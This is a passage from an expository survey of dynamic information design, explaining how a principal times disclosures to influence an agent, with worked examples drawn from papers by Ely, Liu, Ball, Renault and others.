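|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 1 | 0.800 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.815 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 0.837 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 0.854 |

When the owner is more patient, a smaller chance of news is enough to reward him for taking a* each quarter. The consultant can then lower his belief in smaller steps and request a* at beliefs closer to 0, where he gives up the least by taking it. The lottery doesn't benefit from this, because it always leaves his belief at 1/3. As δ approaches 1, the number of quarters grows without limit, but her payoff approaches only 31/36, or about 0.861.

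If a* is the agent's best reply at some beliefs, the principal may instead bring him to such a belief, stop disclosing and have him take a* forever. Zhao and colleagues show exactly when this can happen. Let p̲ be the lowest belief at which a* is a best reply, and let q∞ be the highest belief at which the agent would take a* once in return for a signal that either reveals ω1 or lowers his belief to p̲. If q* is above q∞, he may take a* forever from priors between p̲ and q∞. Otherwise, he may do so from any prior between p̲ and 1, because the initial disclosure can bring his belief into the range between p̲ and q∞. From all other priors, he learns the state with certainty in finitely many periods.

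Both outcomes can occur in the variant where the present product earns the owner 3/4. He prefers that product at beliefs between 1/4 and 3/8, and q∞ is 13/28. Zhao and colleagues use a cutoff of 3/8 here, so from any prior between 1/4 and 1 he may keep the product forever. At a prior of 1/2, the policy is the best upfront disclosure, which splits the prior once, into 3/8 and 1.

At a prior of 0.4, the consultant can either split the belief into 3/8 and 1 before her first request, or first ask for one quarter of a* and then reveal ω1 with probability 0.08. If she asks first and then does not reveal ω1, his belief falls to 8/23 and he keeps the present product from then on. Both policies earn her 0.96.

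At a prior of 3/20, which is below 1/4, she does better by letting him learn the state eventually. Until she reveals the state, she asks for a* at beliefs of 3/20, then 2/19, then 1/12, and he knows the state by the fourth quarter. This earns her 251/320, or about 0.784. An upfront signal could persuade him to keep the product forever, but only with probability 3/5.

### Checking a proposed policy

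A principal can test a candidate policy without solving the whole problem again. She first checks that it is feasible, meaning that at each step the agent's possible new beliefs average to his previous belief, he is willing to obey, and he receives the utility he was promised.

She can then look for signs of waste. If the agent returns to a* after taking another action, she can improve the policy by bringing the later plan forward. If he takes another action without knowing the state, she can tell him the truth without making herself worse off, and use his gain to reduce what she promises him elsewhere. If he strictly prefers to obey a request for a*, she should check whether she has promised too much. Full disclosure after two quarters fails this last check because it promises the owner slightly more than he needs to obey.

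The lottery passes all of these checks and still isn't optimal in the consultant's example, so a policy that passes may yet leave room for improvement. For a proof, the principal needs the policy's value at every belief and promise, which we can call Ṽ(p, w). Zhao and colleagues prove that a feasible policy is optimal if Ṽ is concave in p and w together, never rises with w, and satisfies

Ṽ(p, m(p)) ≥ (1 − δ)v(a*, p) + δṼ(p, w(p))

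at every belief in Q1. The last condition means that she cannot gain by asking for a* now, promising w(p) and then returning to the policy.

The consultant's payoff from the lottery is not concave in the belief. At a belief of 1/2 the lottery earns her 1/2, but if she first splits that belief into 1/3 and 1, she gets 4/5 with probability 3/4, for an expected payoff of 0.6. She can also do better at the original prior of 1/3 by revealing ω1 with probability 1/12 after the first quarter of a* and otherwise starting a new lottery at belief 3/11. The new lottery is worth 12/17 to her, so her payoff from the start rises from 0.8 to 1/2 + 1/2 × 11/12 × 12/17, or about 0.824.

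## Projects the agent can quit

The company owner can return to his present product in any quarter, but people often can't return to something they have given up. A researcher who abandons a project may lose his place in the laboratory, and a student who leaves a degree may not get back in. In each period, such an agent either works or quits for good. Like the judge, he has only two actions, and for some projects the principal should again disclose at the start and stay silent afterwards. For other projects, she can do much better by waiting.

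The two-action proof requires that a period of a* in a given state be worth the same to the agent whenever it comes. Projects don't meet this condition, because the first week of a ten-week job brings only effort and the whole reward comes in the tenth. The agent therefore chooses how many weeks to work, from zero to ten, so he effectively has eleven actions, each with its own payoff in each state.

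The principal must also deliver any information she promises as a reward while the agent is still working, because quitting is permanent and the information is worth nothing to him afterward. It can help him drop a bad project early or keep him from giving up on a good one.

Making quitting permanent does not by itself make upfront disclosure suboptimal. If the judge could never detain the suspect again after releasing him, the prosecutor could still get 0.6 and no more, because her upfront signal never requires the judge to resume convicting and the limit on wrongful convictions applies to every policy. Whether upfront disclosure is optimal depends on how the agent's payoff builds up as he works.

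### A task of unknown length

Ely and Szydlowski study a task that takes longer if it is hard than if it is easy. The principal knows which it is, but the agent does not. Each week of work takes effort, and the agent gets a reward only if he finishes. Liu notes that in their model the principal can keep the agent working after the task is complete, because the agent can't see for himself that he is done.

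Suppose a week of work costs the agent 1 and the reward is 6. An easy task takes four weeks and a hard one takes nine, and the prior probability of a hard task is 2/3. The principal wants as many weeks of work as possible. For simplicity, neither party discounts. An easy task leaves the agent with 6 − 4 = 2 and a hard one with 6 − 9 = −3, so he would not start a task he knew was hard.

With a single disclosure at the start, the agent will never plan to work for nine weeks, because the effort would outweigh the reward. He will work for four weeks, hoping the task is easy, if he thinks the probability of a hard task is 1/3 or less. The best upfront signal lowers that probability to 1/3 half the time and otherwise reveals that the task is hard, so the principal gets two weeks of work on average.

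She can get more by moving the goalposts.

1. Before he starts, she reveals a hard task with probability 2/3 and never says that an easy one is hard. If he hears nothing, which happens with probability 5/9, his belief that the task is hard falls to 2/5.
2. She says nothing for three weeks while he works.
3. She then tells him the truth. If the task is easy, he works for one more week and stops. If it is hard, he has six weeks left at a cost of 6, so he is just willing to finish.

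The average is now 5/9 × (3/5 × 4 + 2/5 × 9) = 10/3 weeks.

The news that a task is hard has to wait because the agent compares the reward only with the work that remains. After two weeks, a hard task still needs seven more, and he would quit if he knew. After three weeks, it needs six more, and the reward is large enough for him to continue. He can't recover the three weeks he has already worked, so he finishes a task he would not have started had he known it was hard.

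He is willing to take this gamble because the initial disclosure gives him a 3/5 chance of gaining 2 and a 2/5 chance of losing 3, which average to zero. At the prior, he would lose 4/3 on average.

No other policy gives the principal more. The agent's expected payoff must be at least zero, so the average number of weeks he works cannot exceed 6 times the probability that he finishes. He gains at most 2 from each easy task he finishes and loses at least 3 on each hard one, so the probability that he finishes a hard task is at most 2/3 of the probability that he finishes an easy one. He finishes an easy task with probability at most 1/3, and therefore finishes any task with probability at most 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9. This means he works at most 6 × 5/9 = 10/3 weeks on average.

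If hard tasks are rare, the principal can also hide from the agent that he has finished. Suppose the prior probability of a hard task is only 1/5 and she says nothing for the first four weeks. The agent could then stop and collect 6 with probability 4/5. But if the task is hard, he needs five more weeks, and finishing it is still worth 6 − 5 = 1 to him. Because of that possibility, he is willing to work for another quarter of a week before she tells him whether he is done.

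In the three-step policy, the agent's belief jumps when he learns the truth after week three. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) calls such a jump "teleporting" the goalposts. It shows that the principal can instead "inch" the goalposts by changing his belief gradually, and that she then never wants to depart from her plan.

### Waiting before a single decision

In other problems, the agent makes one permanent decision and the principal wants him to delay it. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a prosecutor values both a conviction and a long trial, perhaps because she is paid partly by the hour, while the jury is worse off with each day of waiting. Her best single signal is worth nothing to the jury, just as it was to the judge, so the jury has no reason to sit through a longer trial to get it. To prolong the trial, she has to offer more information than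 she would need for a conviction alone.

What she looks for depends on which trials she wants to prolong. If she prefers the delay to come before convictions, Koh and colleagues find that she should search for an alibi. Each day without one makes guilt more likely, until the jury is ready to convict. If she prefers quick convictions, she should search for a fingerprint. (Both results assume that she is relatively averse to risk over how long the trial lasts.)

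In *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020) study a decision-maker who also gets public news. In one application, a regulator (the agent) decides when to recall a drug, and a firm (the principal) wants him to wait longer than he would choose to. (Their paper uses "agent" and "principal" the other way round.) Neither the regulator nor the firm knows at first whether the drug is harmful, but the firm can run tests and must disclose the results.

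A public index of risk, X, moves randomly over time. A recall at index X gives the regulator θX − 1, where θ is 1 if the drug is harmful and 0 if it is safe. The firm gets θX − k, where k is greater than 1, so it prefers a later recall. Both parties discount the future, so if X starts at X0, a payoff that arrives when the index first reaches x is worth (X0/x)^β times as much today, where β depends on the discount rate and on how the index moves. Let β be 2.

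If the regulator gets no information from the firm and believes with probability p that the drug is harmful, he does best to recall it when the index reaches 2/p. At p = 1/2, he waits until X = 4. His expected payoff from the recall is then 1/2 × 4 − 1 = 1, which is worth X0²/16 at the start.

If the firm commits to revealing the truth when the index reaches x, the regulator will then recall the drug only if it is harmful. His expected payoff at that point is 1/2 × (x − 1), which is worth 1/2 × (x − 1) × X0²/x² at the start. This is at least X0²/16 if x is at most 4 + √8, or about 6.8. The firm can therefore delay the recall of a harmful drug until the index reaches about 6.8 instead of 4, and avoid a recall if the drug is safe.

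Orlov and colleagues prove that full disclosure after a delay is the best policy under commitment. It keeps a safe drug on the market as long as the firm could hope for and a harmful one as long as the regulator will tolerate. Disclosing anything earlier would only give the regulator a reason to act earlier. The exception is a firm that itself wants a harmful drug withdrawn before the index reaches 6.8. Such a firm prefers withdrawal at 2k, so with k = 3 it discloses at 6.

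That firm does not need commitment. When the index reaches 6, the firm already wants to reveal that a drug is harmful, so the regulator can count on the disclosure. He is also better off than with no information, because he learns the truth before he would stop waiting.

With k = 5, the firm would like a harmful drug to stay on the market until the index reaches 10. If it promised to disclose at 6.8, it would prefer to stay silent when the time came. The regulator knows this and is ready to recall the drug at 4. Without commitment, the firm can only release information little by little, which Orlov and colleagues call pipetting. Whenever the index rises to a new high above 4, the firm runs a test with a small chance of proving harm. If the test finds nothing, the regulator's belief that the drug is harmful falls just enough to keep him waiting. By the time the index reaches 5, the firm has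 proved harm with probability 1/6, and otherwise his belief has fallen to 0.4.

When the index reaches about 5.6, the regulator's belief reaches 0.36. He is then willing to wait until the index reaches 10, when the firm will want to reveal the truth, so the firm stops testing until then. The small tests do not raise the regulator's expected payoff at the start. For the firm, they are a poor substitute for commitment, and Orlov and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why drug companies hand trials over to outside research organisations.

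The results are different if the principal wants the agent to act sooner, like a product manager who is keener on a launch than his chief executive. If the manager can commit to a disclosure policy, his best choice can be to send one imprecise signal at the start and nothing afterwards. If he can't commit, there is an equilibrium in which he discloses everything immediately, because if he held back, the executive would expect him to disclose soon and would wait. For some priors, the manager does worse in this equilibrium than if he had no information to disclose.

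Koh and colleagues prove that a principal who wants to influence the timing of a single decision never needs to commit to later disclosures. Their result covers a state that stays fixed, so it is consistent with the drug example, where the public index keeps changing.

### Projects that never get closer to the end

Liu studies projects on which the agent makes no visible progress. The postdoctoral researcher pays a cost of c per month until the project succeeds, and success arrives at a constant rate λ. After a year of failed attempts, he is no nearer to success than on the first day. Success brings him a reward q, which is either high or low, and he and the laboratory head both see it when it happens. If r is his discount rate, then his expected payoff from working until success is

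(λq − c)/(r + λ).

A higher discount rate means less patience. Let the cost be 1, both rates be 0.1 per month, and the reward be 12 or 8. The project is then worth 1 to the agent if the reward is high and −1 if it is low, so he is willing to work if he thinks a high reward is at least as likely as a low one.

If the laboratory head discloses information only at the start, the researcher effectively has two actions, never starting or working until success. He faces the same prospects every month, so a project worth starting is worth continuing. Liu shows that the laboratory head's problem is then the same one that Kamenica and Gentzkow solve. With a prior of 0.3 for the high reward, the solution matches their prosecutor example. She gets the researcher to work with probability 0.6, always on a high-reward project and with probability 3/7 on a low-reward one.

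She could instead say nothing for t months and then reveal the reward. The researcher would start every project and abandon the low-reward ones after t months. He accepts this if

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × (1 − e^(−0.2t)) ≥ 0,

so the longest delay is about 2.8 months. The next table compares the two policies for three laboratory heads with different discount rates. It counts a project that the researcher is sure to work on until success as worth 1 to each of them.

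| Her discount rate (his is 0.1) | Disclosure at the start | Full disclosure after 2.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.77 |

The researcher loses equally under the two policies. With early disclosure, he has a 3/7 chance of working on a low-reward project until it succeeds. With the delay, he is certain to spend 2.8 months on any such project. The delay brings more of the work forward, which helps only a laboratory head who is less patient than the researcher, as with the prosecutor and the judge.

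Liu finds that disclosure over time helps in this model if and only if the principal is less patient than the agent. The principal's best policy is then to wait as long as the agent will accept before disclosing everything. The same condition holds if high-reward projects take longer on average than low-reward ones. In that case, the agent grows more hopeful as he works without success, so he still has no reason to give up halfway.

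The condition changes if high-reward projects tend to succeed sooner, because the agent then becomes more pessimistic the longer he works without success. Suppose a high-reward project succeeds at a rate of 0.2 per month and pays 10, a low-reward one succeeds at a rate of 0.1 per month and pays 5, and work costs 1 per month. The agent gains an average of 1 per month on a high-reward project and loses an average of 1/2 on a low-reward one, so he continues only while his belief that the reward is high is at least 1/3. If he starts with a belief of 1/2 and has no success, it falls to 1/3 after about 6.9 months, and he quits even if the reward is high.

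If the principal discloses information only at the start, she can ensure that the agent finishes every high-reward project only by revealing everything, and she then loses all the work he might have done on low-reward ones. Liu proves that disclosure over time always helps in this model, however patient the principal is; her patience affects only the form the disclosure takes.

If she is at least as patient as the researcher, she says nothing for the first 6.9 months. From then on, if the reward is low, she tells him so at a random time, at a rate of 0.1 per month. A low-reward project now ends, through success or bad news, at a total rate of 0.2 per month, the same rate as a high-reward project. He therefore no longer learns anything from a month in which nothing happens, so his belief that the reward is high stays at 1/3 and he keeps working. If his prior is below 1/3, she needs an initial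 signal to raise it to that level.

If she is less patient than he is, she again discloses nothing for as long as he will accept, then reveals the truth. In this example, the delay lasts about 12.4 months.

The principal who moves the goalposts gains from delay without meeting either of these conditions. Each week of work brings her task closer to completion, so bad news that would make the agent quit today may no longer do so in three weeks. In Liu's projects, bad news makes the researcher quit whenever it comes.

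### When the principal can also pay

Liu also lets the laboratory head pay a wage that depends on the date and the project's quality, but not on effort or success. The best policy still reveals information in the same way. In *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2025), the principal can also pay for success and choose when to tell the agent that he has succeeded.

The agent works in private towards a single success, which only the principal can see. Each month of work costs him c and is worth 1 to her, even after he has succeeded, so she may want to keep him working without telling him. She sets a prize for each possible date of success and pays it at the end, so that the payment doesn't reveal early that he has succeeded. The agent can pause and restart whenever he likes, and neither party discounts future payoffs.

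The agent needs the smallest prize to keep working if the principal tells him as soon as he succeeds, because until then he knows that his work still counts. But he stops once he hears the news. If she stays silent, he works for longer but needs a bigger prize to continue, because he suspects that he may already have succeeded.

Ely and colleagues prove that she should use both methods, in this order:

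1. During the silent phase, he works without any feedback.
2. During the transparent phase, he learns at once if he has succeeded, including during the silent phase, and stops when he has.

The silence comes first because hiding information later requires raising more prizes. A later period of silence needs a bigger prize for success at that time. The principal must then raise every earlier prize too, or the agent could slack off and try to succeed when the prize is bigger. Silence at the start avoids this problem because there are no earlier prizes to raise.

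Suppose success arrives at a constant rate of 0.1 per month of work and c is 1/4. Keeping a successful agent at work at month t then costs the principal

c × (1 + e^(0.1t)).

This is 0.5 at the start, 0.66 after five months and 1 after about eleven. A month of his work is worth 1 to her, so she ends the silent phase after eleven months. The prize is 7.5 for a success during that phase and 2.5 for a later one. If c were 1/2 or more, she would never gain overall from hiding a success, so she would be open from the start.

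This result depends on the agent being able to pause. If he could only quit for good, he could not wait for a better prize, so a large later prize would not force the principal to raise the earlier ones. Ely and colleagues point out that she could then disclose nothing, have him work the whole time and pay him no more than his effort costs.

The principal also loses if the agent might discover his success on his own. If he does so with probability 1/2, the silent phase in the example still lasts eleven months, and its prize falls from 7.5 to 5. But he now stops early half the time, and the principal is worse off overall.

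As evidence, Ely and colleagues cite David Maister's 1993 study of professional partnerships. Maister observed that partners often avoid telling associates how they are performing in order to prolong the trial period, a practice he advised against. A sharper test would be whether many associates are promoted together once partners disclose this information, and whether those promoted earlier receive larger rewards. Data from some big firms do show larger rewards for early promotion, but other theories predict them too.

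Silence followed by openness may not be the best policy in richer settings. Tian (2026), in *Endogenous Information Design and Informational Evolution in Dynamic Economic Systems with Incentives and Learning*, studies work that both produces information and uses up future opportunities, such as scarce testing capacity. The best disclosure may then be partial, and the two phases appear only under extra conditions. Tian also shows that the principal can't in general choose the disclosure rule first and the pay afterwards, because what she discloses changes how much pay the agent needs.

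The best policy in each setting is as follows.

| Setting | What the principal reveals | When | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task of unknown length (Ely and Szydlowski) | Some hard tasks, then the full truth | At the start, then once a hard task is within reach | The remaining work no longer costs more than the reward |
| One permanent decision that she wants to delay, with commitment (Orlov and colleagues) | Everything | After a delay | The agent waits for the information |
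| The same without commitment, with strongly opposed interests | Bad news in small doses, then everything | When he is about to act, then at her own preferred point | He does not trust a promise to disclose sooner |
| Good projects no quicker than bad ones, principal at least as patient (Liu) | Some bad projects | At the start | Delay would bring her no gain |
| Good projects no quicker than bad ones, principal less patient | Everything | As late as he will accept | She gets more work early |
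| Good projects quicker, principal at least as patient | Bad projects | At random times, once he would otherwise quit | It stops him losing hope |
| Good projects quicker, principal less patient | Everything | As late as he will accept | It keeps him working and brings the work forward |
| Pay for a success that only she can see (Ely and colleagues) | Nothing, then any success | After a silent phase, if effort is cheap enough | Hiding a success costs more as time passes |

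## States that change and agents who do not look ahead

Many agents care only about the current period. Gan and colleagues mention ride-sharing users, who each appear briefly and then leave. The principal can't reward such a myopic agent with later information, so she gains nothing by making her signals depend on what he did before.

If the receiver is myopic and the state is fixed, the sender can do no better than to disclose only at the start, however many actions the receiver has. Her expected payoff in any period is the average of v(p) over the beliefs he might then hold. Those beliefs average to the prior, so she can't earn more than V(p0) in any period, and the best single disclosure at the start earns her V(p0) in every period. The consultant therefore gains nothing by delaying disclosure to a myopic owner.

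When the state changes, information disclosed at the start goes out of date, so the principal may have to keep disclosing even though the agent doesn't care about what he will hear next.

### When to let an e-mail beep

In *Beeps*, Ely (2017) studies a principal who watches a changing state and sends messages about it. In his main example, a worker stops to check his e-mail once he thinks the probability that he has new mail is above p*. The principal wants him to keep working for as long as possible, and she controls the beep that announces new mail.

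Suppose that p* is 1/2, that a message arrives every 10 minutes on average, and that the worker knows the inbox is empty at first. A disclosure at the start would then tell him nothing. If the computer never beeps, after t minutes he thinks that a message has arrived with probability 1 − e^(−t/10). This reaches 1/2 after 6.9 minutes, and he checks. If the computer beeps at every arrival, silence proves that the inbox is empty, so he works until the first message comes, which takes 10 minutes on average.

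The principal could also let each message trigger a beep only with probability z. If λ is the arrival rate, Ely's (2016) online appendix to *Beeps* gives the average working time as

(1 − (1 − p*)^(z/(1 − z))) / (λz).

In the example, the best z is about 0.79, which keeps him working for 11.7 minutes.

A delayed beep works better than a coin toss. Suppose the computer always beeps 6.9 minutes after a message arrives. A worker who has heard nothing knows that the inbox was empty 6.9 minutes ago. The probability that something has arrived since then is 1/2, so he keeps working. When he hears the beep, he knows he has mail and checks.

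| Beep policy | Average working time in minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 6.9 |
| At every arrival | 10 |
| At an arrival with probability 0.79 | 11.7 |
| 6.9 minutes after the arrival | 16.9 |

No policy can do better than the delayed beep. At time t, the worker's possible beliefs must average to the true probability that a message has arrived, 1 − e^(−t/10). He works only at beliefs of 1/2 or less, so the probability that he is working is at most 2e^(−t/10), or 1 if that is smaller. The delayed beep reaches this limit at every moment, because he works for certain during the first 6.9 minutes and after that with probability e^(−(t − 6.9)/10), which equals 2e^(−t/10).

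Ely's general method extends the concave closure to a changing state. Let f(p) be the belief to which p drifts by the next period if the agent hears nothing, and let W(p) be the principal's best average payoff. Then W is the concave closure of

(1 − δ)v(p) + δW(f(p)).

With δ = 0, this is the problem Kamenica and Gentzkow solved. Otherwise, W appears on both sides of the equation, and the principal can find it by repeated substitution. Two familiar rules still hold. If v(p) is convex, she should disclose everything in every period, and if it is concave, she should never disclose anything.

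The appendix also lets the state switch back, for example because a colleague answers the mail first. Without messages, the worker's belief that mail is waiting settles at a long-run level. If that level is p* or lower, the principal can eventually go silent and he will work forever. If it is higher, she uses a second message to bring him back to work after a beep. She always sends it when the mail has gone, and sometimes when it hasn't, with a frequency chosen so that the message lowers his belief exactly to p*.

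### Disclosing as little as possible in each period

With the delayed beep, the worker never learns more than is needed to keep him working now. *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2014) examines when this is a good rule in general. In its model, an adviser earns a fee each time an investor makes a short-run investment, which the investor does whenever he expects at least to break even. The greedy policy uses the least informative signal that maximises the adviser's payoff in the current period.

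Suppose the investor gains 1 from investing in a good market and loses 1 from investing in a bad one, so he invests if he believes the probability of a good market is at least 1/2. Each quarter, the market stays as it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise, it is redrawn at random and is good with probability 0.3. The investor's initial belief that the market is good is also 0.3.

The greedy signal splits this belief into 1/2 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. By the next quarter, the belief of 1/2 drifts to 0.4 and the belief of 0 drifts to 0.15. The adviser again splits each belief into 1/2 and 0, so the investor invests with probability 0.8 if his belief was 0.4 and 0.3 if it was 0.15. The overall probability of investment is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, and it stays at 0.6 in every later quarter.

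She does much worse with a single signal at the start. The best such signal raises his belief to 0.7 with probability 3/7. He then invests in the first quarter and in the second, when his belief has fallen to 1/2, but never after that. If δ is 1/2, her payoff is 3/7 × 3/4, or about 0.32. Telling him the truth every quarter would give her 0.3.

Renault and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is always optimal with two states, whatever the discount factor and however the state moves. Part of the reason is that while the investor is already willing to invest, more information can't raise the adviser's current payoff, and anything she could tell him today she can still tell him tomorrow. The choice is harder when he isn't willing, because a signal then brings some investment now but leaves her less to disclose later.

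With three states, that drawback can be decisive. Renault and colleagues' counterexample works with the following numbers. The investor gains 1 in a boom, loses 1 in a slump and loses 1/99 in a flat market. At first he thinks a boom has probability 0.02 and a slump 0.98. Each quarter the market turns flat with probability 1/2, and once flat it stays flat.

The greedy adviser recommends investment in every boom and in an equal number of slumps, so the investor invests with probability 0.04. Otherwise, he learns that there is a slump. A boom can no longer follow, so he never invests again, and the adviser's average payoff is at most 0.04.

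If she says nothing in the first quarter, the probabilities become 0.01 for a boom, 0.5 for a flat market and 0.49 for a slump. She can now recommend investment unless there is a slump. The small chance of a boom offsets the small losses in a flat market, so he invests with probability 0.51. With δ = 1/2, the second quarter alone adds about 0.13 to her average. The greedy adviser uses the small chance of a boom to offset slumps, but a quarter later it would have offset a much larger probability of a flat market.

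This failure depends on an unusual starting belief. Renault and colleagues study markets that keep their state until a random shock, then draw a new one from a fixed distribution. If the investor's first belief equals that distribution, as it would in a market that has been running for a long time, the greedy policy is optimal with any number of states. From other starting beliefs, some optimal policy eventually becomes greedy and stays that way.

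Recent work keeps the myopic agent but changes the principal's payoff or what she knows. In *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025), the principal's payoff may depend on the state as well as on the agent's action. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading while Learning*, study a seller who learns about the quality of her own product over time while a new customer arrives each period. Even if the quality never changes, she can't fully disclose it at the start because she doesn't know it yet.

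### Old news as a reward

The principal's optimal policy is sometimes the same for an agent who looks ahead as for one who does not. Ball (2023), in *Dynamic Information Provision*, notes that a 2015 version of Ely's paper reached the same solution for a forward-looking agent, and attributes this to the agent having only two actions. In Ball's own model, the agent can choose any number as his action, and the principal gains a great deal from the agent's patience.

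One of Ball's motivating cases is a leaker who wants slanted coverage from a news outlet. The facts are a number θ, and the editor's coverage is a number a. The editor loses (a − θ)², so he wants to match the facts. The leaker loses (a − θ − β)², so she wants coverage that exceeds the facts by β. If the editor's belief has variance v and he sets his coverage b above his best estimate, his expected loss is b² + v and the leaker's is (b − β)² + v.

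Uncertainty hurts both the editor and his source. A myopic editor would never slant his coverage, so the source would do best to always tell him everything. Full disclosure is also best if she can't see what he publishes. Her only reason to withhold information is that a far-sighted editor will slant his current coverage to get future leaks.

Ball first works through two periods. Suppose that β is 4, that nobody discounts, that the editor's initial variance is 5, and that the facts change between the periods by a random amount with variance 1. In the second period, the leaker tells him everything if he slanted his coverage as she asked, and nothing if he didn't. Without her help, his variance would then be v + 1, where v is what remained after her first leak. He is therefore willing to slant by b as long as

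b² ≤ v + 1.

She has to choose between accurate coverage and slanted coverage:

| First leak | Variance v | Slant b | Her loss in the first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Part of the facts | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Nothing | 5 | 2.45 | 7.4 |

The partial leak is best. In the second period he has nothing left to wait for, so he doesn't slant and she loses 16, bringing her total loss to 23. If she told him everything at the start and then stayed silent whatever he did, she would lose 16 in the first period and 17 in the second.

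The consultant could not achieve the outcome in the first row of the table. The editor already knows all the facts and still slants his coverage by 1, because the facts are about to change and he will need his source again. How much an early leak weakens her position depends on how persistent the facts are. She could reveal today's facts without weakening it at all if they had nothing to do with tomorrow's, but telling him everything would end her influence if the facts never changed.

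In the full model, time is continuous and the facts drift randomly. The leaker needs a way to control the editor's uncertainty at every moment, and Ball proves that delayed reports are always enough. She tells him exactly how things stood some time ago. Because the facts partly persist, this old news narrows down how they stand today, leaving him uncertain only about the change since then. She can shorten the delay to inform him better or lengthen it to let his uncertainty grow. This lets her produce any path of uncertainty that never rises faster than it would if she said nothing.

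The best policy shortens the delay until it disappears. Ball plots a case in which β is 3, both parties discount at a rate r of 3, the facts have a volatility σ of 2, and a persistence parameter κ of −1/2 pulls them back towards their average. If his unit of time is a year and the editor starts out uncertain enough, the policy runs as follows:

| Day | What the leaker has revealed | Variance | Slant |
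|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A noisy report | 3.13 | 3 |
| 49 | The facts as of day 0 | 0.50 | 1.76 |
| 75 | The facts as of day 66 | 0.09 | 1.32 |
| 100 and after | The current facts | 0 | 1 |

At first the coverage is inaccurate and has all the slant she wants. The editor accepts this because his information is improving quickly. As it improves, he has less left to gain, so she has to ask for less. From day 100 she keeps him fully informed, and he slants his coverage by

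σ / √(r − 2κ) = 2/√4 = 1

for as long as the relationship lasts. This is the most she can ask of a fully informed editor who fears only that she will stop. If β were 1 or less, she could have her ideal coverage from the first day and would never hold anything back.

When the facts do not change randomly (σ = 0), the slant and the variance shrink towards zero but never reach it. The consultant's owner, by contrast, learned the state by the fifth quarter. The difference comes from the quadratic payoffs, under which a very small slant does the editor almost no harm, so even a little remaining uncertainty is worth trading.

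If the leaker knows about several independent matters, she should reveal the least persistent first and the most persistent last. Knowledge of a persistent fact stays useful for longer, so the editor will slant his coverage more in exchange for the same reduction in his uncertainty about it.

A gradual policy suits Ball's leaker because she also benefits when the editor is well informed. *Dynamic Information Design* (2020) derives a more abrupt policy for the case where the state changes, both parties are far-sighted, and the end date is fixed. The principal says nothing until a certain time, then sends one deliberately imprecise signal, and tells the truth from then on.

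### Computing a policy when actions move the situation

In the examples so far, the agent's actions don't affect the state, but in other problems they do. A driver who follows a navigation app changes his position with every turn, which determines what advice he will need next. Computer scientists model such problems as Markov decision processes, in which the agent's action at each step helps determine the next position. In the persuasion version, both parties see the current position, but only the principal sees a new fact drawn at random at each step, such as the traffic ahead.

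Gan and colleagues show that the best advice for a myopic agent can be found by solving a linear program, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. For a far-sighted agent, they look for the best memoryless policy, whose advice depends only on the current position and the hidden fact. Even approximating it roughly is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, the share of the best payoff that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee shrinks almost as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of positions with a hidden fact.

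They avoid this problem by assuming an agent who plans ahead but always believes that the current advice is the last he will get. The principal can compute a policy for this agent in three steps.

1. For each position, work out what the agent could earn from there on with no advice at all.
2. Add this amount, suitably discounted, to his immediate payoff from each action that leads there.
3. Solve the problem as if he were myopic and had these new payoffs.

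She can then give the same advice to an agent who looks ahead, and threaten to stop if he disobeys. Each piece of advice is worth following even without the threat, so he obeys, and she earns what she would have earned from one who does not look ahead. The policy is fast to compute but need not be the best, because she asks for nothing in return for her later advice and so may leave him a rent.

Gan and colleagues tested their policies on random problems with ten positions, ten actions and ten possible hidden facts, and on simulated road networks. The principal earned clearly more by advising the agent than by staying silent. In the random problems, when her interests didn't conflict with the agent's, she earned almost as much as she could have by choosing his actions herself.

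*Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* traces the difficulty to restricting the platform to memoryless policies. Its example fits a ride-sharing platform that wants drivers to go to a distant airport. Some drivers arrive with a passenger and have already earned enough from the trip. Others would arrive empty, so they will go only if the platform promises them a good match there. A memoryless policy has to treat both groups alike at the airport because they are now in the same place. The best memoryless policy earns the platform 25, compared with 30 if the platform can take into account how each driver arrived.

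The same conflict makes memoryless policies hard to compute. In the paper's proof, the agent can reach each of many positions by two routes. He will take the first only if he expects good advice at the end, but when he arrives by the second, the principal would rather give him none. She has to find the smallest set of positions at which to give good advice that still makes the first route worthwhile for him. This amounts to finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link, which is NP-hard.

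Allowing memory vastly increases the number of possible policies but makes the problem easier, because the algorithm can again track a promised payoff instead of the whole past.

1. Choose a grid of possible promises, from zero up to the most the agent could earn.
2. Begin with the last step. For every position and every promise on the grid, find the advice that earns the principal most while giving the agent at least what she owes him.
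3. Move back one step. Choose the advice for that step together with the promise to carry into each possible next position, using the payoffs already computed. The agent must receive what he is owed and must want to obey every recommendation.
4. Repeat until the first step, where she owes him nothing yet.

Because the promises lie on a grid, the agent may lose a little by obeying. In a problem with H steps, a spacing of ε/(2H) keeps that loss below ε. With ten steps, payoffs between 0 and 1 per step and ε = 0.1, the spacing is 0.005, giving 2,001 possible promises at each position. The principal earns at least as much as under the best policy that the agent would obey without any loss. The computing time is polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the problem.

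The algorithm can ignore the agent's belief because the hidden fact is new at every step, so he learns nothing about the current fact from earlier messages. The consultant and the leaker have to account for what the agent already believes.

*Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (2023) extends these models by giving the agent private information too, which the principal has to elicit while she discloses her own. Its optimal policies again generally depend on history. *Information Bargaining* (2025) reinterprets persuasion as bargaining and cites the threat used by Gan and colleagues as an example, since threatening to end cooperation is also a common bargaining move. All the policies above assume that the principal knows how likely each hidden fact is. According to *Sequential Information Design* (2022), a principal who still has to learn these probabilities can't commit to recommendations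 that the agent is sure to want to follow.

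## When the promise of later information fails

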